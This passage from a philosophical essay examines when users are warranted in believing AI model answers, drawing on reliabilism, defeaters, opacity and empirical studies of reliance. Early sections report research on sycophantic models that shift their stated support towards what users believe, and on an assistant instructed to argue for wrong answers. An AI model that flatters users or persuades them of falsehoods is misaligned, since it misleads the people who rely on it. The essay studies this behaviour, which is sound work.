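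Batista and Griffiths caution that the game is abstract and its stakes are low. People may hold political or social beliefs more firmly, which could weaken the effect, or chatbots may be more likely to avoid giving offense on those subjects, which could strengthen it. The experiment does not show why the default chatbot behaved as it did. It may have learned that users reward agreement, or it may have treated a stated hypothesis as a request for examples that fit it.

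### How much models agree, and how users react

Recent models vary greatly in how far they follow their users. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how much the support that 18 models expressed for a claim changed with the user's apparent credence in it. The score is 100 times the slope of the model's expressed support against the user's apparent credence, both in log-odds. A score of 28 means that when a user's apparent credence goes from 0.5 to 0.9, a model that would otherwise express 0.5 expresses about 0.65. Among leading models in conversation, scores ranged from about 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When users gave the models a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing something based on it, the scores rose to between 17 and 70. The researchers used other language models to judge how much support each text expressed,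 and they did not study the effect on users' beliefs.

To examine how users react, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran GPT-5.4-mini in its ordinary form and in three versions with different instructions. One version put accuracy above agreement, and the other two were sycophantic to different degrees. After a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, 81.9% of the accuracy-first version's final answers were right, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

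In a separate study, 200 people each talked with one version of the model about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction on average, and the ordinary version 4.26 and 4.41. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often.

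These ratings measure approval and trust, but Naveed and Fain also asked participants how confident they were in their own opinions. Average confidence rose by a similar amount with every version. However, participants lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. That difference is suggestive, but the overall test across the four versions fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The policy questions had no answer key, so nobody can say whether losing confidence brought anyone closer to the truth.

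The study's results suggest that training an assistant on users' ratings may make it worse at telling them they are wrong. They do not show that people prefer falsehoods, because the researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its disagreement.

### Learning from an assistant's record

People can learn to distrust a bad assistant if someone tells them when it has erred. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both reliance and credence. University students answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time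 or never. On the fifth, which the student had felt unsure about, it always argued against the student's answer. Only one of the two groups of students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question and how far their confidence moved towards it. Moving from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other counts as 100 points.

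| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% (+48) | 90% (+46) |
| Half right | 80% (+30) | 88% (+43) |
| All wrong | 61% (+19) | 89% (+45) |

Feedback made a large difference, but most students still deferred to the assistant even after feedback had exposed four of its errors. Without feedback, the assistant's record had no effect. Students also relied heavily on the assistant before they had evidence that it was reliable, and relied on it less once they saw errors.

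The students without feedback had little evidence for distrusting an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student was confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two. An assistant that was right every time disagreed with the student on the two she had got wrong, and one that was wrong every time disagreed on the two she had got right. In both cases the assistant agreed with her twice and contradicted her twice. A user who judges a source by whether it fits her own beliefs should therefore trust the two about equally. The only other clue was the quality of the arguments, and by the fifth question it had made no difference.

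It was also sensible for a student to change her answer to the fifth question if she thought the assistant knew more than she did. Students without feedback began with an average confidence of 23 on a scale where 0 is a pure guess, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.61 in their own answer. A student with that credence should have switched if she thought the assistant was right more than about 61% of the time.

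A later experiment ruled out this excuse. Its final question repeated the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students without feedback, 38% gave up their correct answer to an assistant with a perfect record and 48% to one that had been wrong every time, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 67% and 21%. Far fewer students switched, with or without feedback, when the assistant stated its answer without any argument.

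Students had some ability to tell true advice from false. When the assistant contradicted a confident answer to their first question, they switched 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. The difference disappeared on questions they were unsure about, probably because they knew too little to spot a bad argument. Unlike ordinary assistants, the one in these experiments was instructed to persuade people of false answers, so the percentages do not measure how often everyday users are misled.

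Other work supports the idea that people respond to a known error rate. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated accuracy, and the accuracy participants observed, affected their trust much more than the confidence score attached to each prediction. After watching a model's predictions, participants tended to trust it more if it was right at least 70% of the time and less otherwise. These results are about trust, but trust changed in the direction that calibration requires.

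### Rejecting good advice

A user can also trust an instrument too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The rate at which people agree with a system does not show which error they are making, because 80% agreement might be too high for one system and too low for another.

People can trust an instrument too much and too little in the same experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the incorrect advice. They responded appropriately in 63.9% of trials, but would have done so in 75% if they had accepted all the advice. More detailed advice and explanations changed how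 often participants followed the AI, but did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

The experiment measured only reliance, and someone who overrides an assistant may still give its answer a credence of 0.45. That would be reasonable if she had strong evidence of her own, but on average the participants' own judgment hurt them more than it helped. This fits older research on human advisers, summarised by Marcoccia and colleagues, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when giving it equal weight would make them more accurate.

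Under-reliance complicates the case for warnings. A warning that lowers confidence in every answer helps a user who gives 0.97 to an assistant that is right 80% of the time, but harms one who already rejects too many correct answers. General warnings may also have little effect. Jones and colleagues told every student to think critically because the adviser might be wrong, but the students without feedback still deferred to it heavily. A more specific warning can change behaviour, but it needs to be accurate. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of a model's output reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

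In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, some with confidence labels, percentages or sources. These additions had small effects on how accurate the answers seemed and how much people trusted the chatbot, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers with or without these additions.

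Interviews with eight users suggest one reason confidence labels may not work as intended. Some users took a confidence percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she would not need to. Even a perfectly calibrated label could mislead her, because she would treat a probability as the result of a check.

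## Whether reliability can justify a belief when the user cannot see it

Few users see a tally of an assistant's right and wrong answers. Few people know the error rate of their own eyesight or memory either, yet hardly anyone thinks they should therefore stop believing what they see or remember. Reliabilists explain this by saying that a belief is warranted if its source is reliable, whether or not the believer knows that it is. If they are right, a user can be warranted in believing a reliable assistant's answer without knowing that the assistant is reliable.

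### Process reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave the theory its best-known form. He observed that people ordinarily count beliefs as justified when they come from sight, memory or good reasoning, which mostly lead to truth, and as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often lead to error. He therefore proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it. In the terms used here, this is a theory of warrant.

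Goldman thinks a believer can be justified without knowing that the process is reliable or being able to defend the belief. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence years ago and has since forgotten the evidence is still justified, in his view, even if she can't say why she believes it. The process doesn't have to be perfect either, so some justified beliefs are false. He declines to say how reliable it must be, because he thinks the ordinary idea of justification is too vague to supply a figure.

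The assistant gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. If 80% is reliable enough, a user who has never seen the tally is justified in believing every answer, including the 200 false ones. If the standard is 90%, she isn't justified in believing any of them. But Goldman also holds that beliefs from more reliable sources are more justified, so even then the answers would give her more warrant than guesses would. The strong claim is therefore false on either standard. However, the theory does not support her credence of 0.97. It concerns outright belief, and the natural way to extend it to credences would tie her proper credence to the assistant's accuracy of 0.8, which she doesn't know.

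Goldman, with some hesitation, counts only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process that forms a belief. The assistant then belongs to the user's surroundings, like the light in which she sees a tree. Her process is to read a sentence on a screen and believe it, and the assistant's accuracy matters because it affects how often that process gives her true beliefs. Two users can therefore have different amounts of warrant for the same answer, because someone who believes whatever appears on any screen uses a worse process than someone who believes only assistants she has tested.

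Inference needs a different standard, since good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. Goldman requires only that inference be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly produces true beliefs from true ones. He admits in a note that a long series of fairly reliable steps may be very unreliable as a whole, and that his theory would still count the result as justified. Suppose a user asks ten questions, each building on the previous answer, and the assistant has a 90% chance of being right each time if its earlier answers were right. The chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

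### Norman and Truetemp

The best-known objections to reliabilism involve people with reliable powers they know nothing about. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York City. The simplest form of reliabilism implies that this belief is justified (Beddor 2026, *Reliabilism and its Rivals*).

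BonJour thinks Norman's belief about where the president is is irrational whether or not Norman thinks he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no reason for that belief, so it can't make his belief about the president rational. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he should dismiss the thought as an unfounded hunch.

In Keith Lehrer's version, a surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. *Mr. True-Temp* (2006) reproduces Lehrer's description, in which a sensor no larger than a pinhead sits unnoticed on the man's scalp and a tiny computer makes him think of the correct temperature. In Beddor's retelling, Truetemp suddenly thinks that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, believes it and never checks. Lehrer holds that the belief is not justified. Most people cannot judge the temperature so precisely, and Truetemp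 has no reason to think he is different.

Some philosophers respond with cases in which unseen reliability does seem enough to justify a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts one from Amia Srinivasan. Nour, a British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a friend whose father is polite to her all evening. She leaves convinced that he is racist but cannot point to anything he did. He is racist, and she had registered subtle cues without noticing them. Srinivasan thinks Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that Nour's case differs from that of BonJour's Norman because there is nothing strange about picking up cues one can't describe, whereas Norman has strong reason to distrust a hunch about the president's location. BonJour stipulates that Norman has no evidence either way, but Schwarz finds that hard to imagine.

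Goldman made a similar reply in 1986, which Beddor develops. Norman should reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now that his odd hunches kept turning out to be true. The absence of this evidence is a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the warrant his belief would otherwise have. To test this diagnosis, Beddor imagines Norman as a baby, too young to have had a chance to notice such a pattern. Through clairvoyance, the baby believes that his father is in the kitchen. Beddor is inclined to think this belief is justified, but acknowledges that others still find something wrong with it.

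Jack Lyons argues instead that the problem is where the power came from. On his view, a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through some mix of innate constraints and learning. This rules out beliefs produced by an implant but allows those of an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance. Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. He imagines the alien's cousin, who was born without the power but acquired an even better version from radioactive waste an hour later, and thinks her beliefs are just as justified.

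James Beebe's *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* (2004) questions whether Lehrer's story contains enough detail to support any verdict. New perceptual faculties normally develop through a long and difficult process of adaptation, so the surgeon would have had to do much more than implant a device under the scalp. Beebe finds that readers who realise this stop thinking that Truetemp's beliefs would be unjustified. Readers' reactions are weak evidence, but the original objection rests on them too. Zalabardo's *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* makes a more general objection to BonJour's argument, which is that it relies on a highly questionable idea of what it takes to be rational and responsible.

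An assistant's user differs from both Norman and Truetemp because she knows that her belief came from a machine's answer to her question. BonJour's complaint that Norman has no apparent way of knowing the president's location does not apply to her, but his demand that she have some reason to think her source is reliable still does. If Srinivasan is right about Nour, she may not need such a reason. If the problem is a defeater, whether her belief is justified depends on what else she knows. Most adults have heard that chatbots make things up and also that many people find them useful. This evidence is mixed, whereas Norman's all counts against him and the baby has none.

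Norman and Truetemp could also have checked their beliefs. Suppose Truetemp gives himself only a 1% chance of having a perfect sense of temperature, and thinks that otherwise his hunches are random guesses spread evenly over 200 possible readings. If a thermometer reading matches his hunch to a tenth of a degree, that 1% rises to about 67% under the model of a source that is either reliable or random. A second match on another day raises it above 99%. Real assistants are not simply perfect or random, but a few checks on questions with many possible answers can still give a user some of the evidence that Norman and Truetemp lack.

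One compromise is to recognise two kinds of justification. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models pass on information reliably and so provide reliabilist justification, but that knowledge requires reflective justification. A person has reflective justification when she understands why a claim is true or, failing that, consistently evaluates the reliability of her sources. A user who has no record of the model's reliability, and no interest in one, does neither. Hila fears that people who get correct results this way will stop trying to understand them. That may be a serious loss even if the results are warranted, but Hila assumes that the models are reliable, and their reliability varies greatly with the question.

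### Entitlement and proper function

Burge calls warrant without a reason "entitlement". It comes from a competence that is reliable in normal conditions. Beddor places Burge among several philosophers who define a process's normal conditions as those in which it can fulfil its function.

The competence a user brings to an assistant is her ability to read a text and take in what it states. She probably developed it on texts by people, and someone who writes fluently and in detail about a subject often knows something about it. If those are the normal conditions, a reader who mistakes an assistant's answer for the work of a knowledgeable person may be entitled to believe it even if it is false, as the demon's victim is entitled to her beliefs. But under Burge's test, entitlement also depends on the information a person has. A user who knows that a language model wrote the answer also knows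 that its fluency is not the sign of knowledge it would be in a person's writing. She needs a reason to trust the answer, or a competence developed with such systems.

Plantinga's four conditions (proper function, a suitable environment, a design plan aimed at truth, and a good chance of success) apply to a believer's faculties, so testing an assistant against them means treating it as part of the process that produces the user's belief.

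A language model can function properly and still be wrong. Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that a calibrated base model will produce false birthdays for people it has too little information about, so a false birthday is not a sign that the model has broken down. The suitable environment is presumably the range of questions for which developers trained and tested the system. The forecasting model may have been outside that range when its stated probabilities ranked its answers less well on news from another source. The design must also succeed often enough, and an assistant could meet this condition on one set of questions and fail it on another.

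The aim at truth is the hardest condition to assess. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that language models are indifferent to truth. They use Harry Frankfurt's definition of a bullshitter as someone who, unlike a liar, does not care whether what he says is true. ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, they argue, because the model is designed to produce humanlike text.

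An instrument can give warrant even if it is indifferent to the truth. A thermometer is indifferent to the temperature, but its maker designed it to track the temperature. Beddor makes a similar point about a car's fuel gauge, which gets its function from its designer's intentions. The aims behind an assistant are more mixed. Pretraining rewards likely text, and later training may reward answers that match an answer key or that users like. The assistant's design aims at truth to the extent that answer keys shaped it, but truth is at best a by-product of training on users' approval.

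Reliabilists and proper functionalists disagree about an assistant that is right 99% of the time only because true answers happen to please its users. Goldman's theory would count beliefs in its answers as justified, but Plantinga's would not, because the assistant's design does not aim at truth. The charge that a system is indifferent to truth thus matters a great deal on Plantinga's theory, but on simple reliabilism it matters only if the indifference makes the system less accurate.

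### The comparison with sight and memory

If an instrument could give warrant only when it completely separated its true outputs from its false ones, human faculties would not give any either. Beddor describes a gallery visitor, Dina, who sees a sculpture that looks red. A white sculpture under well-hidden red lights would look exactly the same to her. False memories can likewise feel like true ones. If the assistant's answers give no warrant because its false answers can look like its true ones, then what Dina sees gives her no warrant either.

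Red sculptures nearly always look red and white ones rarely do, so the likelihood ratio is high. A red appearance is therefore good evidence for a viewer's belief that a sculpture is red, even though some white sculptures would look identical. An unmarked answer from a fairly accurate assistant supports a belief for the same reason.

A defender of the strong claim can reply that sight and memory do give people partial signals of error. In Goldman's own examples, a man who thinks he has seen a mountain goat has a better justified belief if he had a good look at it from 30 yards than if he glimpsed it from far away, and a distinct memory justifies more than a hazy one. If he identifies animals correctly 98% of the time at close range and 62% at a distance, and half his sightings are at each range, his overall accuracy is 80%, the same as the assistant's. But he can give his close sightings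 a credence of 0.98 and his distant ones 0.62, while the assistant's user has no way to vary hers because its tone is always the same.

People also get years of feedback on their faculties. Someone who misjudges a step stumbles, and someone who misremembers where she left her keys doesn't find them there. An assistant's user gets similar feedback on some tasks, such as programming, where the code runs or crashes, but she may never find out that it gave her a wrong date in medieval history. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students who were not told about the assistant's errors trusted it as much after four wrong answers as after four right ones.

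These differences are real, and partial signals explain why someone may be more confident of a close sighting than of an average answer from an assistant, but they do not show that a source without such signals gives a belief no support. If the man could not tell how far away the goats were, he could still give each sighting a credence of 0.8.

Infants are also a problem for the argument from feedback, because they have had little time to learn how reliable their eyes are. If Burge is right that a small child is warranted in believing what she sees, warrant doesn't require a personal history of feedback. The relevant feedback could have come earlier, when natural selection favoured animals that saw well. But an assistant's developers also corrected it against known answers before the user encountered it. If past correction that a child knows nothing about can support her warrant, we need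 a further argument to show that such correction can't support the user's.

### The generality problem

Reliabilism requires a figure for how reliable the process behind a belief is, but that process can be correctly described in many ways, each of which may give a different figure. This is called the generality problem. In an example that Beddor adapts from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, a woman called Smith looks out of her window one Tuesday afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process behind her belief could be described as perception, vision, vision in good light, or vision on a Tuesday afternoon. As Goldman noted, a description may even be so narrow that it fits only one belief, in which case the process is either always right or never right.

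The same thing happens with an assistant. Suppose a law firm asks it 1,000 questions, 900 about capital cities and 100 requesting a citation to a court case.

| Process | Questions | True answers | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing the assistant | 1,000 | 941 | 94% |
| Believing it about capital cities | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Believing it about case citations | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Believing it about famous cases | 40 | 36 | 90% |
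| Believing it about obscure cases | 60 | 14 | 23% |

A lawyer who accepts a citation to an obscure case is using a process that is right 94%, 50% or 23% of the time, depending on how broadly the process is defined. Even the 94% depends on the user's mix of questions. If a firm asked the same assistant 900 questions about citations and 100 about capitals, only about 55% of the answers would be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which covers situations linked to the one in question. The 94% is a global figure and the 23% is closer to a local one, but the distinction does not settle which figure determines the lawyer's warrant.

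Goldman suggested that the processes relevant to justification are neutral about content. If the Pope were infallible, inferring whatever he asserts would be a perfectly reliable process, yet Goldman thought the resulting beliefs would not be justified. His restriction excludes this process because the process accepts only inputs of the form "the Pope asserts this". The restriction would also seem to exclude believing whatever a particular assistant answers. The lawyer's process would then have to be broader, such as believing confident text in general, and this assistant's record would determine only a small part of that process's reliability.

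Other philosophers have looked to ordinary language. Martin Jönsson showed people clips from two television crime dramas and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 questions, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. He also asked one group how reliable the characters' processes were and another how justified their beliefs were. Beddor reports that the two sets of ratings were strongly correlated. So people may agree on how to describe a process more often than the problem suggests. But most people would probably say that the lawyer "asked the chatbot". Under that description the 94% figure would apply, and her belief in a citation that is probably false would look well justified.

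Cognitive science does not obviously help either. Lyons would describe a process by the mental algorithm behind the belief and the psychological variables that affect it, such as attention. This works well for sight, where poor light changes how the visual system operates. But the lawyer may read the assistant's answers about a capital city and an obscure case in the same way, because the difference in reliability lies in the assistant.

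Juan Comesaña proposed that the relevant process is always forming the belief on the basis of the person's evidence for it. Beddor replies that evidence raises the same problem. The lawyer's evidence might be that the assistant gave this citation, or that it gave this citation for an obscure case. Beddor concludes that evidentialists, who hold that justification depends on how well a person's evidence supports a belief, face the generality problem as much as reliabilists do.

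Credences face a corresponding difficulty, the reference-class problem of which group of cases should set a probability. The Brier score gives a partial answer. Someone who gave every answer in the table a credence of 0.94 would score about 0.056. Using separate credences for capitals and citations would improve the score to 0.034, and also separating famous cases from obscure ones would improve it to 0.023. If the share of true answers in each group is known, dividing the questions more finely never makes the score worse.

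The lawyer has to estimate the shares, and she has fewer checks for smaller groups. If she has checked only two obscure citations and both were correct, the uniform prior gives the next one an expected accuracy of 0.75, although the true share is 0.23. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest group for which she has enough evidence, and to draw on broader groups when the evidence is thin. This rule makes her proper credence depend partly on what she knows about the assistant, so anyone who accepts it concedes something to evidentialists. A lawyer who knows only the overall tally and has no reason to suspect that citations are different follows the rule if she gives the obscure citation a credence of 0.94. An externalist who uses the narrower process would say that her warrant is much weaker than that credence suggests, however careful she has been.

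### Defeat by a known error rate

Evidence that a source makes mistakes can destroy the warrant for a belief even when the belief is true. Goldman imagines a man whose parents tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that nearly all his memories from that time are false. The story is made up, but he has excellent reason to trust his parents. He still believes his memories. The memories are accurate and come from a reliable process, but his beliefs are no longer justified.

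Goldman explains this by adding a condition to his theory. A belief isn't justified if the person could and should have used another reliable process that would have led her to give it up. The man could have considered what his parents' evidence implied. Goldman applies the condition to the use of evidence a person already has, but not to every search for new evidence. On this account, a user can lose her justification by ignoring a known error rate, but she doesn't automatically lose it by failing to look an answer up in an encyclopedia.

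Beddor finds problems with this condition, partly because a defeater can itself be defeated. Suppose a gallery employee tells Dina that the red-looking sculpture is white and stands under red lights. Then the curator tells her that the employee is thinking of another exhibit. Dina seems justified again in believing that the sculpture is red, yet believing the employee is still a generally reliable process that would have led her to give up that belief.

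Beddor borrows an alternative from John Pollock, which evaluates reasons in rounds. All three of Dina's reasons count in the first round. In each later round, a reason counts only if no reason that counted in the round before defeats it. In the second round, the staff member's remark defeats what Dina saw and the curator's correction defeats the remark, so only the correction counts. In the third, what Dina saw counts again, because the remark did not count in the second. Nothing changes after that, so her belief is justified.

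Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that one's grounds for the belief are not properly connected to the truth. The remark about the lights undercuts Dina's belief even if she thinks it doesn't settle what colour the sculpture is.

An error rate of 20% doesn't fully fit either of these. As the river example showed, an answer from such an assistant is still evidence. Learning the rate is more like hearing that one in five of the red-looking sculptures in the gallery is really white. If Dina has no other evidence, she should lower her credence to 0.8, but what she sees still supports her belief. The round-by-round method can't represent this directly, since each reason either counts or doesn't. Beddor also outlines a probabilistic approach, which is better suited to partial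 defeat.

An instrument with a 50% error rate gives no support for its answer to a yes-no question, but it still gives some when a question has many possible answers. If half of the assistant's case citations are false, the lawyer should not believe a citation outright, but she has good reason to look up that case before any other.

Whether a user should still believe an answer outright after learning how reliable the assistant is depends on how much credence belief requires. Suppose it requires a credence of 0.9. A user who properly had a credence of 0.95 in an answer, and then learns that the assistant is right 80% of the time, must stop believing the answer, although her credence falls by only 0.15. If she then learns that all the assistant's errors were about medicine, and her question was about history, she can properly believe the answer again.

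How much a warning should change a user's credence depends on what she had already taken into account. A notice that an assistant "can make mistakes" gives no error rate, and it adds nothing for a user who already allows for errors. Someone who already gives each answer a credence of 0.8 has no reason to change it when she hears that a fifth of the answers are false. If the user in the running example hears the same figure and keeps her credence at 0.97, she can no longer defend it by saying she had no reason to doubt the assistant.

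## Whether opaque systems must be explained or only tested

A user who knows that a fifth of an assistant's answers are false has reason to ask how it arrived at a particular answer. Nobody can fully explain this to her, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Some think she needs an explanation before she can properly rely on the answer, while others think good evidence that the system is reliable is enough.

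### Secrecy, complexity and opacity in principle

Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, take these elements to be the steps that justify the result, as the lines of a proof justify a theorem. A person may not know the steps because she has no access to them or because there are too many to check. The same process can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another. A program that displays "hello world" is not opaque to someone who wrote it in machine code and knows how the processor's circuits work.

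Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to remove, because a company that withholds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could publish them at any time. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) follows Jenna Burrell in distinguishing secrecy from two other sources of opacity. One is technical illiteracy, which education can remedy. The other is the scale and character of machine learning, which would prevent even an expert with full access from understanding the model. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications to produce one token, and a person working through them at one per second without rest would need about 250 years.

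Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if a person, given her nature, could not know all its relevant elements. Durán and Formanek take "could not" to mean could not within the ordinary limits of human time, space and mental capacity. Most scientific computing is essentially opaque in this sense. Humphreys had earlier traced the problem to speed, since a person could in principle examine each step of a computation that ran slowly enough.

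Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that a trained neural network is mathematically transparent, because it is one long function and every number in it can be inspected. But nobody can say in general how its parts relate to the subject it was trained on. Someone could spend 250 years working through the multiplications behind a recommended dose and still not know why the model's output was 5 mg rather than 50 mg.

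### The case for transparency

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) opposes the view that a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and she has reason to think this account is correct. The paper's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. Researchers used it in 2020 to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A diagram showed that baricitinib acts on a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells and on others involved in signalling between cells. Some rival drugs acted only on the first protein. A pharmacologist could assess these reasons without knowing how often the system had been right before.

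An explanation can also expose a bad reason for a correct answer. In a well-known case, a program that distinguished huskies from wolves relied on whether there was snow in the photograph. Its answers could be right as long as the wolves stood in snow, but anyone who learned that it relied on snow would know when to stop trusting it.

Durán and Jongsma object that transparency only moves the problem from one algorithm to another, because the tools that produce such explanations are usually opaque themselves. A program may display a heat map of the pixels that supposedly determined a diagnosis, but the doctor then needs a reason to believe the heat map.

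This objection shows that an explanation needs support, and testing can provide some. If a tool indicates that snow determined the answer, a researcher can paste the same animal onto grass and see whether the answer changes. A tool that passes many such tests has a track record of its own. The case for transparency therefore depends partly on testing, so the two approaches are less opposed than they first appear.

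### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek's alternative is computational reliabilism, which they developed for computer simulations. On this view, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. This is process reliabilism applied to computers, except that researchers who call a method reliable must also give reasons for saying so. Those reasons may depend on further methods that also need support. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain ends, so they have no advantage over defenders of transparency on that point.

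They list four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. Verification and validation are the strongest because they draw on mathematics, while expert knowledge is weak by itself because it may reflect one person's peculiarities.

A hospital might use a language model to read letters from family doctors and list each patient's drugs and doses.

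**Verification** establishes that a program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it. The hospital can verify the software around the language model, for instance by checking that the whole letter reaches the model and that the list goes into the right patient's record. It can't verify the language model this way, because nobody has written down the correct procedure for reading a letter, so there is nothing to compare the weights with.

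**Validation** compares a system's outputs with the facts. Suppose pharmacists make their own lists from 1,000 randomly chosen letters and find that the model's list is right for 980. This is good evidence that about 98% of its lists from such letters are right. The test does not show which 2% are wrong, or how the model will do on letters from a new clinic with different abbreviations.

**Robustness analysis** examines whether a result holds when researchers change how they model the problem. In Durán and Formanek's example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of populations linked by travel, agreed closely on its timing but differed by 5–10% on how many people it affected. Both used the same initial conditions, so comparing them could not have revealed a mistake in those conditions. The hospital can reorder a letter's paragraphs or try a second language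 model and see whether the list changes. A change would expose a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that the list is correct, because different models often make the same errors.

A history of use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But suppose staff have reported 12 errors in 200,000 letters. If the validation figure is right, about 4,000 lists were wrong, so the number of reports is low mostly because people missed the errors. The history also covers only one particular system, so it becomes much less informative if the supplier replaces the model.

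Expert knowledge helps people choose sensible assumptions and recognise results outside the expected range. A pharmacist would probably notice a tenfold overdose, but would be much less likely to notice 10 mg in place of 5 mg if both are common doses.

Together these sources could justify a high credence in the model's list from an ordinary letter, even though nobody knows how the model processes the letter. They provide much less evidence about unusual letters and very rare mistakes.

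Durán extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three groups. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy and tolerance of changed conditions. The second is scientific practice, which covers how well the system implements relevant concepts and theories. The third, which he calls the social construction of reliability, covers debate, replication and other scrutiny by scientists and the public.

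Durán uses the wider list to criticise a program that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify about 1,850 identity photographs as showing criminals or non-criminals. He reports its accuracy as about 95%, but that figure is the area under its ROC curve (0.954), not the share of photographs it classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the program on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine. Durán still considers the program unreliable, because it implemented no theory of crime and used only facial features.

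Without a theory, the program's right answers give little reason to expect success on other photographs. For example, if the two groups of pictures came from different sources, the program could have learned to recognise the source. The random labels would not rule this out, because they would remove that pattern too. This is the best reply to a strict reliabilist, who may wonder why a missing theory should matter if the answers are right.

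### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys argued that a reliabilist who only counts errors overlooks how bad they are. A face-recognition program might identify suspects correctly in almost every case and then make one outrageous misidentification. That error barely changes the program's accuracy, but Humphreys thinks it can stop us from regarding the program as reliable. Durán reports this argument and tries to answer it in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025).

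Durán's most dramatic example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance software failed when converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

Durán first separates random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error recurs when someone independently runs the algorithm again under similar conditions, the error is probably systematic. If it doesn't recur, it may have been random, and the algorithm may still count as reliable.

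For systematic errors, he asks what was wrong with the evidence for reliability, and his remedy depends on the answer:

- The evidence may hold only under certain conditions. A face-recognition system tested on bare faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Users should suspend their reliance on it for masked faces until the masks come off or someone improves the method.
- The evidence may be of the wrong kind, as with the program that classified criminals by their faces. Users should give it up when a better indicator of reliability becomes available.
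- Relevant evidence may be missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán's remedy is scrutiny by doctors and other experts, who can override the algorithm's result.

The advice about masks is sound, and amounts to judging a system by its record in the relevant conditions. The treatment of random errors is less convincing. Suppose the hospital's language model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of inventing a fatal dose in any letter. Running the same letter again would almost never reproduce the error, but about ten such errors would occur in 100,000 letters, and calling each one bad luck would not make patients safer. Expert scrutiny is also more likely to catch NarxCare's mistake when it wrongly flags a patient than when it wrongly fails to flag one, because doctors may not think to investigate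 a patient who wasn't flagged.

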